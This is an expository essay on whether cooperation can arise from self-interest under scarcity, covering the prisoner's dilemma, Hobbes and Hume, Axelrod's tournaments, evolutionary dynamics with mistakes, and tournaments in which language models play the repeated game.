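# Can cooperation be derived from self-interest under scarcity? Evidence from game theory, evolution and artificial agents

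## What it would mean to derive cooperation from self-interest

Game theorists and biologists use "cooperation" to mean accepting a loss so that another agent gains a larger benefit. Political philosophers have long asked whether agents that pursue only their own ends would ever cooperate. Axelrod (1981) gave the question its best-known modern form in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, where he asked under what conditions cooperation emerges in a world of egoists without central authority. The question gets harder if the agents have limited ability to reason and there is not enough for everyone, as is normal for animals, for most people through history and for programs that have to pay for their own computing time.

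The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked it out at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story: two accomplices sit in separate cells, and each may stay silent, which helps the other, or confess, which helps only himself. With points in place of prison terms, and Row's points first, the game looks like this:

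| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

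The players also don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense. "Self-interest" here means only that an agent pursues its own ends and gives no weight to the other player's. The points can stand for anything an agent wants, so two people raising money for rival charities can face the same payoff table as two thieves.

Biologists often prefer a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator gives up c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector gives up and gives nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone cooperator loses 1 while the other player gains 3. This version is less general, because defecting saves exactly c whatever the partner does, whereas in the table above it gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. But apart from scale, the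 payoffs depend only on the ratio c/b. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) can therefore express the average rate of cooperation in a repeated donation game as a function of that ratio.

If two such agents meet once, choose independently and care only about their own scores, they defect, however clever they are. Any derivation of cooperation has to change something in this set-up, for instance by having the agents meet again or letting each inspect the other before choosing.

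### Four claims under one word

The claim that cooperation "can be derived" from self-interest may mean any of four things, and it is easy to prove one of them but claim to have proved another.

The weakest claim is that a cooperative equilibrium exists. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't, since a player who switches to defecting goes from 3 to 5. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts without collaboration or communication, so "non-cooperative" describes how the players choose and does not mean that they are hostile. Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't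 show that players will reach it. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, and the definition doesn't determine which one a country will get. Similarly, when the same two players expect to meet many times, the prisoner's dilemma can have equilibria with a lot of cooperation, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium too.

A stronger claim is that no rare alternative can displace cooperation once it is common. Biologists call a strategy with this property evolutionarily stable. If E(X, Y) is what strategy X earns against strategy Y, then X is stable when, for every alternative Y, either E(X, X) > E(Y, X), or the two are equal and E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y). That is, against the established strategy, the newcomer must earn less than the established strategy does, or they must tie there and the newcomer must earn less against other newcomers than the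 established strategy does. Defection is stable in the one-shot dilemma because a rare cooperator among defectors earns 0, while defectors earn 1 from each other.

Some equilibria fail this test. If each player can hurt the other without gaining or losing anything, everyone refraining is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody profits from starting. But if a few players in such a population do hurt others, they score exactly as well as everyone else and can multiply by luck, so the peace may not last.

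Researchers are still studying stability in this sense. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterizes the stable norms for populations in which people help according to how a partner has treated others, assessments are public and mistakes happen. Which norms persist once established is a separate question from how a population of defectors would come to adopt one, and this result addresses the first.

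The third claim is that cooperation arises where there was none. This is harder to establish because the first cooperator gets nothing from each defector it meets, while the defector gets 5. Cooperators need something to keep them from dying out while they are few, such as chance, relatedness or a tendency to meet mostly one another. Axelrod's word "emergence" suggests this third claim, but arguments that use the word sometimes show only that cooperation would be stable if it were already established.

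The last claim is about motives. Selection might produce agents that value cooperation and would continue to cooperate even when it did not benefit them. Hume drew this distinction in 1740 in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he asked separately how people come to establish rules of justice and why they then see a moral beauty in keeping them. A program that repeats its partner's last move can cooperate for a thousand rounds without valuing anything. As long as cooperation is beneficial, the program may behave the same way as an agent that values cooperation, and observers can tell them apart only by removing the benefit.

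The cases from Axelrod's tournaments to the AI agents of 2026 support some of these claims and not others. They also differ in how much thinking the agents do. Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited memory, computation or foresight. For example, a player that remembers only its partner's last move cannot carry out a plan to defect on the hundredth round. Such limits can help cooperation if a player misses a profitable betrayal, or hurt it if the player misses the long-run gain from restraint. Evolutionary stability doesn't require players to understand the game, since inherited strategies can compete without that understanding, while the textbook argument for a Nash equilibrium usually assumes players who know the game and work out their best replies.

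### Where scarcity enters

The standard repeated game contains no measure of scarcity. Points add up, and the thousandth is worth as much as the first. A player that scores 0 in ten straight rounds enters the eleventh on the same terms as everyone else, and the supply of points never runs down. A result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore does not by itself show whether players would cooperate under shortage. To study that, one has to add scarcity to the game, and there are three places to add it.

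Scarcity can change both b and c. A loaf means more to a hungry person than to a full one, so when a well-fed agent gives one to a starving agent, c is small and b is large. This favours sharing when people run short at different times. When everyone runs short at once, the giver needs the loaf about as badly as the receiver does, so c rises close to b and neither gains much, if anything, from trading favours. When everyone is full, b falls towards zero. The effect of scarcity on the ratio of b to c therefore depends on who is short and when.

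Shortage can also lower the continuation probability w, the chance that the same two agents will meet again, because either may die first. Many models include a survival threshold, an amount of food, energy or money below which an agent dies or stops running. Suppose that each of two agents independently survives from one meeting to the next with probability 0.99, and that only death can end their meetings. Then w is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and they can expect about 49 further meetings (w/(1 − w)). If each survives with probability 0.9, w is 0.81 and they can expect about 4. A favour that the receiver has to return later is much less worthwhile in the second case, even with b and c unchanged.

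Another case is a stock that use depletes, such as a fishery, a pasture or a shared budget. The usual illustration is the tragedy of the commons, in which every farmer prefers to graze a cow on the common land, but the land fails if too many do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a simple payoff table in which everyone gets a benefit if more than n people pay a cost. With ten farmers, for example, each might get a benefit of 5 if at least six hold back, and holding back might cost 2. If six others hold back, a farmer gets 5 by grazing and 3 by holding back. If only three others do, the farmer gets 0 by grazing and −2 by holding back. In both situations grazing gives the higher payoff, as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. But if exactly five others hold back, a sixth saves the pasture, so the farmer gets 3 by holding back and 0 by grazing. Self-interest favours restraint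 only in that situation, and it never does in the two-player dilemma.

This table still leaves out the distinctive feature of a stock, that using it in one period changes the game in the next. Fish caught this year do not breed next year. An agent alone with a fishery would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back. Sharing the fishery undermines that reason, because others may take whatever the agent leaves.

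### Hobbes and Hume

The classic statement of the idea that scarcity breeds conflict is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that people are equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so everyone has some hope of getting what they want. If two people then want a thing they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies. He lists three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, meaning distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. The first two correspond quite closely to the two halves of the argument for defecting. Competition matches the preference for 5 over 3, and diffidence the preference for 1 over 0. Distrust alone can cause conflict, because people who would be content with modest holdings strike first in case their neighbours are not content.

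Hobbes's account complicates the slogan in two ways. First, he says that competition for riches, honour and command leads to enmity, and material abundance cannot put everyone in command. Second, conflict causes some of the shortage, since people who cannot count on keeping a crop do not plant one.

He argues that each person has reason to give up the right to everything if others will do the same, but that nobody has reason to do it alone, since that would be "to expose himself to prey". Promises are not enough, because their strength comes from fear of what follows when someone breaks them, so there must be a common power that keeps everyone in awe. In the table above, a fine of more than 2 points on every defection would make cooperation the better move whatever the other player did. The fine changes the payoffs and leaves self-interest as it is, but it requires someone who can collect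 it.

Hume thought that people could come to cooperate more gradually. Possessions, unlike peace of mind, can be taken without losing their value, and there are too few to satisfy everyone. People learn from repeated trouble that each does better by leaving others' goods alone, provided that the others do the same. He argues that they need no promise to do this, just as two men can row a boat together without one. The desire for gain that could tempt people to steal also gives them a reason not to. The argument depends on how wise or foolish people are, not on whether they are good or wicked.

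The boat is an easier case than the one Hume needs to explain. A rower who stops rowing goes nowhere, so neither has a reason to stop, while a thief among honest neighbours comes out ahead, at least for a while. Hume's argument depends on the proviso that each will abstain only if the others do, and on enough shared experience to make that believable. He also doesn't start from pure egoism. He holds that in most people the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones, and that children learn the advantages of society inside a family. He derives rules among strangers from self-interest, but he assumes affection among relatives from the start.

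His other contribution is to say how much scarcity the argument requires. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), varies the conditions one at a time. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody divides up the air. If everyone cared for others as much as for themselves, there would be no need for it either. In a shipwreck or a besieged and starving city, the rules lapse and people seize what keeps them alive. Rules of justice have a use only between these extremes, where goods are short but work and forbearance can produce more of them. (He adds that the parties must be roughly equal in power, a condition that matters again for agents that others can pause or copy.)

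Hume's claim is about rules of possession, so it does not predict that cooperation in general peaks at moderate scarcity. He says that in a world of plenty the other social virtues would flourish. For a famine, he imagines people dividing the bread equally by force, and asks whether anyone would call it a crime. Cooperation at either extreme would therefore not refute him, although a society that went on respecting property while most of its members starved would be hard for him to explain.

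### What would count against the thesis

The thesis is that agents with their own goals, limited reasoning and too few resources can settle into stable cooperation without anyone having given them cooperation as a value. Evidence against it would be cooperation that appears only when someone has given the agents a group goal or a preference for cooperating.

In the payoff table, partial concern for the other player's points is enough to remove the dilemma. If each player values the other's points at two-thirds of its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 2 = 5, the same as defecting against one. Above that fraction, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does. An experimenter who tells agents to maximize the group's total score gives the other players' points full weight, so the agents' cooperation is not evidence about self-interest. The way to test whether cooperation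 depends on this concern for others is to remove it and run the case again.

It is less clear whether cooperation counts as derived from self-interest when an outside authority fines defectors. The agents remain self-interested, but if the designer supplied the authority, the designer also supplied most of the explanation for their cooperation. Axelrod excluded this case by asking about a world without a central authority. A system of fines that the agents set up and paid for themselves would be different, because each agent would rather let the others pay to punish defectors.

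Language models are the hardest case to judge. Their developers train them on human writing, which is full of advice about fairness and keeping one's word, and then usually train them further to be helpful. An experimenter can delete the group goal from the instructions, but removing what the model learned in training is much harder. Cooperation among such agents is therefore weak evidence for the thesis unless it rises and falls with the incentives.

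## Axelrod's tournaments: cooperation between players who meet again

The simplest change to the one-shot dilemma is to let the same two players meet again. The payoffs stay the same and the players remain indifferent to each other, but if one defects, the other can now defect in return. By the late 1970s, psychologists and economists had written a great deal about this repeated game but very little about how to play it well. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, therefore asked people to send him computer programs that would play it against each other. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes the two tournaments that followed and the theory he built on them.

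Each program could use only the full history of its game with its current partner. It could not make binding threats, see how the partner treated others, leave the game or change the payoffs. Axelrod also required R to be higher than the average of T and S (here, 3 against 2.5), so that two players could not do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

### The two tournaments

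The first tournament drew fourteen entries, mostly from people who had published on game theory, and Axelrod added a program that chose its moves at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points per game. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the simplest program entered. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It cannot outscore its partner in a single game, because it exploits a partner only after that partner has exploited it. Another entry, Joss, played like tit for tat except that it answered a tenth of its partner's cooperative moves with a defection. When the two met, Joss's first unprovoked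 defection led them to take turns defecting, and its second led both to defect for the rest of the game. Joss won 241 to 236, but each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

The high-scoring programs differed from the low-scoring ones in never being the first to defect, leaving aside the last move or two. Axelrod calls such programs "nice". The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points in games with each other, and there were enough of them for those games to raise all their averages.

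Axelrod also found three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had mailed to contestants. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, which makes it more forgiving than tit for tat. Another was a variant of an entry called Downing, which estimated how its partner responded to its moves and then chose the moves that seemed best in the long run. Downing's initial estimate was that partners would not respond, so it opened with two defections, which lowered its score. With a more optimistic initial estimate, it would have won by a wide margin.

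The contestants in the second tournament received all of this information and sent 62 entries from six countries. Each move now had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so w was about 0.9965 and nobody could plan a betrayal for the final move. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, nobody else entered it, and it won again. It scored 434.7 points and the runner-up scored 433.9, while unbroken cooperation would have earned 453.

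The sample program that would have won the first tournament finished 24th in the second. It retaliated only after two defections in a row, so entries such as Tester could exploit it. Tester defected on its first move. If its partner retaliated, Tester cooperated on the next move and played tit for tat from then on. If not, Tester soon began defecting on every other move, which never triggered retaliation from the sample program. But Tester finished only 46th, because it lost more by provoking other programs than it gained by exploiting the forgiving ones.

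Axelrod then simulated what would happen if successful programs multiplied. Each program's share of the next generation depended on its current share and its average score, so if two programs were equally common, one that scored twice as much left twice as many copies. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost vanished. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations while there were still weak programs to exploit. Those programs then died out, and Harrington's program had died out too by the thousandth generation. By then, tit for tat was the most common program and still growing faster than any other.

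The simulation adds a kind of competition that the plain repeated game lacks, since one program's share can grow only if other shares shrink. But 39 of the 62 entries were nice, so conditional cooperators began as a majority and cooperation did not have to arise from nothing. No new programs could appear later to exploit the survivors, either.

### Did tit for tat win because of who entered?

The tournament might have had a different winner if other strategies had been entered. Axelrod accepts that a strategy's success depends on its partners, and proves that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best against all of them. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect from the start, but the best reply to one who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards is never to defect. No strategy can do both, because the two replies require different first moves.

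Axelrod replied by testing how easily the result could have changed. Programs' scores against just five of the entries explained 96 per cent of the variance in their overall scores. So he treated each of the five as representing a group of similar opponents, and the unexplained part of the scores as a sixth group. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time making one group five times as large. Tit for tat came first in five of the recalculations and second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament.

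The six recalculations are a good answer to the worry that the mix of entries happened to suit tit for tat. They are a weaker answer to the worry about programs that nobody wrote, because all six draw on the same entries. The sample program would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, which shows how much a new field can matter. The result also depends on the scoring. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, and if he had counted games won, tit for tat would have finished with none. The tournaments are strong evidence that a simple conditional cooperator does well among programs written by people who expect to meet conditional cooperators, but a claim about every possible rival needs a proof.

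### How likely the next meeting has to be

To work out when a player would gain by departing from tit for tat while everyone else plays it, Axelrod multiplies the payoff of each later move by another factor of w. This factor reflects both the chance that the players won't meet again and any impatience they have. This section treats w as only the probability that the players will meet again.

Someone who cooperates throughout with a tit-for-tat player expects R + wR + w²R + …, which comes to R/(1 − w). Someone who always defects gets T once and then P for as long as the game lasts, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). Constant defection therefore fails to pay if

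R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and solving for w gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A cleverer deviation is to defect, cooperate, defect again and so on. Tit for tat always answers one move late, so this player gets T, then S, then T, for an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Comparing that with R/(1 − w) gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

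With these payoffs, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation is harder to deter than one who always defects. At w = 0.6, for example, cooperating earns 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5 and alternating about 7.8.

No other deviation needs checking. Tit for tat's next move depends only on its partner's last one, so the partner is always in one of two situations: tit for tat is about to cooperate or about to defect. A best reply can make the same move each time a situation recurs, which leaves permanent cooperation, permanent defection and alternation between the two. If neither permanent defection nor alternation does better than cooperation, no other strategy does either. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat therefore withstands every rival exactly when w is at least 2/3.

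"Withstands" has a weaker meaning here than it might seem. Axelrod calls a strategy collectively stable if no lone newcomer can score more against it than it scores against itself. That is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition, and tit for tat doesn't meet it. In a population made up of tit-for-tat players and players who always cooperate, every pairing gives both players the same score. The players who always cooperate can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. The models with mistakes and drift show how this affects cooperation over many generations.

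In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. T − R is then c, and both T − P and R − S are b, so both conditions reduce to w ≥ c/b. If w is greater than c/b, reciprocators do strictly better with each other than either kind of deviator does against them. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for any w above 1/3.

At a w of 0.81, two agents can sustain an exchange of favours only if the giver loses no more than 81 per cent of what the receiver gains. If a general famine raises that loss to 90 per cent, they can no longer sustain the exchange.

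Axelrod gives the example of a failing manufacturer. Even its best customers begin to refuse payment and complain of defects or late delivery, because they no longer expect to need the firm. This is an anecdote, but it matches what the formula predicts when w drops and nothing else changes.

### Getting started among defectors

So far everyone already cooperates. To see how cooperation might begin, take w = 0.9 and work out what each strategy expects from a whole game:

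| | against tit for tat | against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection earns | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players each get 3 points a move, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Against a defector, tit for tat gets 0 on the first move and then 1 a move, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 5 and then 1 a move, for a total of 14. Two defectors each get 1 a move from the start, for a total of 10.

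A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9, while the defectors earn 10. Now suppose a small group of tit-for-tat players arrives, and each member plays a fraction p of its games with other members. Each then averages 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors rarely meet the newcomers, so they still earn about 10. The newcomers do better than the defectors when 21p > 1, or when more than 1/21 of their games (a little under 5 per cent) are with each other.

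For other values of w, the same reasoning gives p > (1 − w)/(3 − w). At w = 0.5 the group needs more than a fifth of its games to be internal. At the w of the second tournament it needs about one in 580. (Axelrod gives one in a thousand, which is slightly too generous.)

Cooperation looks easy to start in this arithmetic largely because the newcomers are clustered. If players meet at random, rare newcomers hardly ever meet one another. With a share x of the population playing tit for tat, each of those players earns 30x + 9(1 − x) and each defector earns 14x + 10(1 − x), so tit for tat does better only when x is above 1/17. Something must either raise tit for tat above that share or bring the first cooperators together. Axelrod suggests that in the early United States Congress, the boarding houses where small groups of representatives lived may have brought them together. Families, where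 Hume's account begins, would also bring cooperators together.

Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players by clustering in the same way. Residents earn 30 with each other, while a defector earns 14 with a resident and only 10 with another defector, so clustering lowers its score. Axelrod compares the process to a ratchet, because a small group of cooperators can move a population from defection to cooperation but no group of defectors can move it back. This depends on w staying high and on nobody making mistakes.

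Universal defection is stable in the same sense as universal tit for tat. The right-hand column of the table shows that against defectors, a defector earns 10 and a tit for tat player earns 9. Universal defection is also stable against any other strategy, for any w, because a player surrounded by defectors gets 0 instead of 1 each time it cooperates and never recovers the loss. So with the same payoffs and the same chance of meeting again, the game has one stable state in which everybody earns 30 and another in which everybody earns 10.

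### The folk theorem

There are many more equilibria than these two. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. In the two-player dilemma, any pattern of play that the rules allow can be an equilibrium if w is close enough to 1 and the pattern gives each player, on average, more than the player could secure alone. Here a player can always secure 1 point a move by defecting.

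Two players could follow a lopsided three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then Column defects while Row cooperates. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on. Row averages only 2 points a round to Column's 3.7 or so, but with w at 0.9 Row still does better by complying. Complying is worth least to Row at the start of the round in which Column defects, but even then it is worth about 18.9 points, while defecting brings 1 point a round from then on, or 10 in total. If Row instead defects in one of the cooperative rounds, the total is 14, while complying is worth at least 20. Column gains more from the arrangement and has even less reason to break it. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players expect it, neither gains by cooperating.

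So this unfair arrangement is an equilibrium, and so are the reverse arrangement, in which Row does the exploiting, full cooperation, and permanent defection. Even players who reason perfectly can't deduce from the payoffs and w which equilibrium they are in. Repetition makes cooperation possible among self-interested players, but something else must determine whether they reach it rather than another equilibrium.

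Cooperation in the trenches of the First World War may have started by accident. Between big battles, British and German soldiers in many quiet sectors of the Western Front refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod's evidence comes from the sociologist Tony Ashworth's 1980 study of diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. The same small units faced each other for long periods, as a high w requires. Restraint often began with a coincidence, such as both sides fetching their rations at the same hour or rain that made fighting impossible. When one side broke it, the other might answer with two or three shots for one. Battalions changed places about every eight days, but the outgoing men explained the arrangement to the incoming ones. The arrangement broke down when headquarters ordered regular raids, which it could verify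 by counting prisoners or casualties, and the units no longer controlled their own retaliation.

The story fits the theory well, perhaps because Axelrod could choose the payoffs to fit. He argues that each unit would have gained by weakening the enemy opposite, since a battle might come later. The case for a prisoner's dilemma depends on that claim. If soldiers in a quiet sector had nothing to gain from shooting, we don't need a repeated game to explain why they held their fire. But the collapse of the peace after the raids is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the peace did depend on each side being able to respond in kind.

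In a 1981 paper in *Science*, Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton extended the argument from soldiers, who could think about what they were doing, to organisms that can't. A bacterium responds to its chemical surroundings, which its neighbours alter, and its responses affect how well those neighbours reproduce. If bacteria inherit these responses, selection can favour conditional cooperation without any organism having foresight. The result for w still holds because it compares total payoffs, regardless of how players acquired their strategies.

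### Reruns with language models

Language models can play the repeated game without a hand-written strategy, and an experimenter can state w in the prompt. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran what they describe as the first evolutionary tournaments of this kind. Most tournaments started with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic programs, including tit for tat, for a total of 24 players. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before every move, the model received a prompt that included the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximize its total score. The model wrote a short rationale and then chose its move. After each of the first four phases, higher-scoring types gained copies and lower-scoring types lost them.

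The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values lie above Axelrod's threshold of 2/3, and the last lies below even the 1/2 needed to deter constant defection. If the models played for points and understood the game, cooperation could survive in the first two conditions and should collapse in the last. These are the shares of moves on which they cooperated:

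| Models | w | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9 | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

When matches were likely to be shorter, Google's models cooperated less. OpenAI's cooperated about as much as before until the last condition, where GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. As a result, it was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24. GPT-4o mini's rationales sometimes mentioned that the match might end soon without treating this as a reason to defect. One rationale cited the 75 per cent chance that the match would end but still chose cooperation because it might build trust.

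The 75 per cent condition nearly removes the benefit of cooperation, so it comes close to testing whether a model would cooperate without that benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating, as a self-interested player should. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating to its own disadvantage, which suggests that its cooperation came from training and depended little on the incentives. Its high cooperation rates at w = 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that cooperation can be derived from self-interest, though they are similar to Gemini's.

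These results call for some caution. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that their makers have since replaced. The overall rates also depend on the mix of partners, which changed as the populations changed. One of their conclusions may come partly from rounding. With the newer models and a 25 per cent chance of ending, the population did not change over five phases, which they take to mean that this horizon especially favours stability. But under their rule, a type with two copies has to score about 12 per cent above average to earn a third, so a population can stay the same while some players do clearly better than others.

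Another tournament, at w = 0.9, included three language models, a program that infers its partner's strategy and a random player. All three models cooperated on more than 90 per cent of their moves. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated slightly more than the other two and was the quickest to return to cooperation after a partner had exploited it. Each model started with 4 copies, and Claude ended with 5, Gemini with 6 and GPT-4o mini with 3.

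Payne and Alloui-Cros think that remembering Axelrod's work could not have helped the models much, because the matches ended at random and the literature contained no games against other language models. But a model that had read that reciprocity benefits players who expect many more rounds could apply the lesson to any partner.

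## Evolving populations that make mistakes: how long cooperation lasts

The proof that tit for tat withstands every rival strategy when w is at least 2/3 assumes that nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them, Row, defects by accident. In the next round Column copies that defection, while Row copies Column's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

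The alternation continues until one player makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects, both keep defecting until the next mistake. Over a very long game, the players both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, both defect in a quarter and alternate in the remaining half. Each averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. Rarer mistakes slow the shifts between these patterns but don't change the long-run average.

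### Two ways to forgive

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which each strategy was defined by two probabilities, that of cooperating after the partner had cooperated and that of cooperating after the partner had defected. They started with about a hundred random strategies and let each become more or less common according to its score. The strategies closest to constant defection usually took over.

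The result changed when the population included a version of tit for tat that made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. At first the near-defectors still multiplied, because there were plenty of indiscriminate cooperators to exploit, and tit for tat almost vanished. Once those cooperators ran out, the few remaining tit-for-tat players did better with each other than the near-defectors did among themselves, and tit for tat spread. It was soon replaced by a more forgiving strategy, generous tit for tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and also cooperates after about a third of defections.

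That fraction follows from the payoffs. Let q be the chance of forgiving a defection, in a game long enough that only averages matter. Someone who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average, which is no better than the 3 points for cooperating if q ≤ 1/2. Someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 for the defection and an average of 3q for the cooperation, which is no better than the 6 points for cooperating twice if 5 + 3q ≤ 6, or q ≤ 1/3. A generous player can therefore forgive up to a third of defections without giving the other player a reason to exploit it. If both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before they return to cooperating.

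No new strategies could appear in that simulation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, added mutation and let players respond to their own last move as well as their partner's. New random strategies arrived about every hundred generations, and every response had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong. The most successful strategy was one they called Pavlov, better known as win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and changes it if the move earned 1 or 0. After an accidental defection in round 3, shown with Row's move first, it recovers quickly:

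| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | C, C | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Two win-stay, lose-shift players | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

In round 3 Row gets 5 and keeps defecting, while Column gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a partner who never cooperates, because it tries cooperating every other round. The defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players earns with the other. In the simulations, the successful versions avoided this tie by sometimes failing to return to cooperation after a mutual defection. In the donation game, a player who defects once against this strategy gains c now and loses b − c in the next round, so the strategy resists defectors only if w ≥ c/(b − c).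 With b = 3 and c = 1, it needs a w of at least 1/2, while tit for tat needs only 1/3. If a shortage raises the cost of helping above half the benefit, win-stay, lose-shift fails at any w, but tit for tat can still survive if w is high enough.

### Why cooperation breaks down again

Cooperation can also break down without mistakes. As long as nobody defects, unconditional cooperators score the same as tit for tat, so they can become common by chance. In a population of 100 tit-for-tat players at w = 0.9, a defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit for tat, so a defector outscores the rest once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, or about 45 players. A single unconditional cooperator's descendants reach that number by chance about once in 45 attempts, and a defector that appears then spreads.

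Mistakes make this worse. In long games, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points each, but an unconditional cooperator paired with tit for tat gets nearly 3, because it never retaliates. Selection then favours unconditional cooperators, whom defectors will later exploit. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this problem by exploiting unconditional cooperators itself. After defecting on one by accident, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators can't accumulate.

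Something similar may happen in group tasks that need a minimum number of contributors. *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a mathematical model in which a few unconditional cooperators help a group get started, but their reliability may encourage others to slack off over time.

A few tit for tat players can be enough to bring cooperation back after defection has taken over. In the population of 100, tit for tat has to grow by chance from one player to about six, the 1/17 threshold for random pairing, before selection favours it. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) describes populations that move from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Under some conditions, they spend almost all their time at tit for tat, so cooperation can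 be common even where it sometimes collapses.

When w is above 2/3, tit for tat is neutrally stable, meaning no single rare strategy can do better than it. But it isn't evolutionarily stable, because unconditional cooperators do equally well.

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that if w is high enough, no strategy that chooses its moves without randomizing, including tit for tat, can resist every combination of rare newcomers. Suppose that a few players arrive who defect on the first move and then play tit for tat. At w = 0.9, an ordinary tit-for-tat player alternates retaliation with them and earns about 23.7. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row ignores the first defection and earns 27. The more forgiving players therefore spread, and once they are common, a program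 like Tester from Axelrod's second tournament can exploit them.

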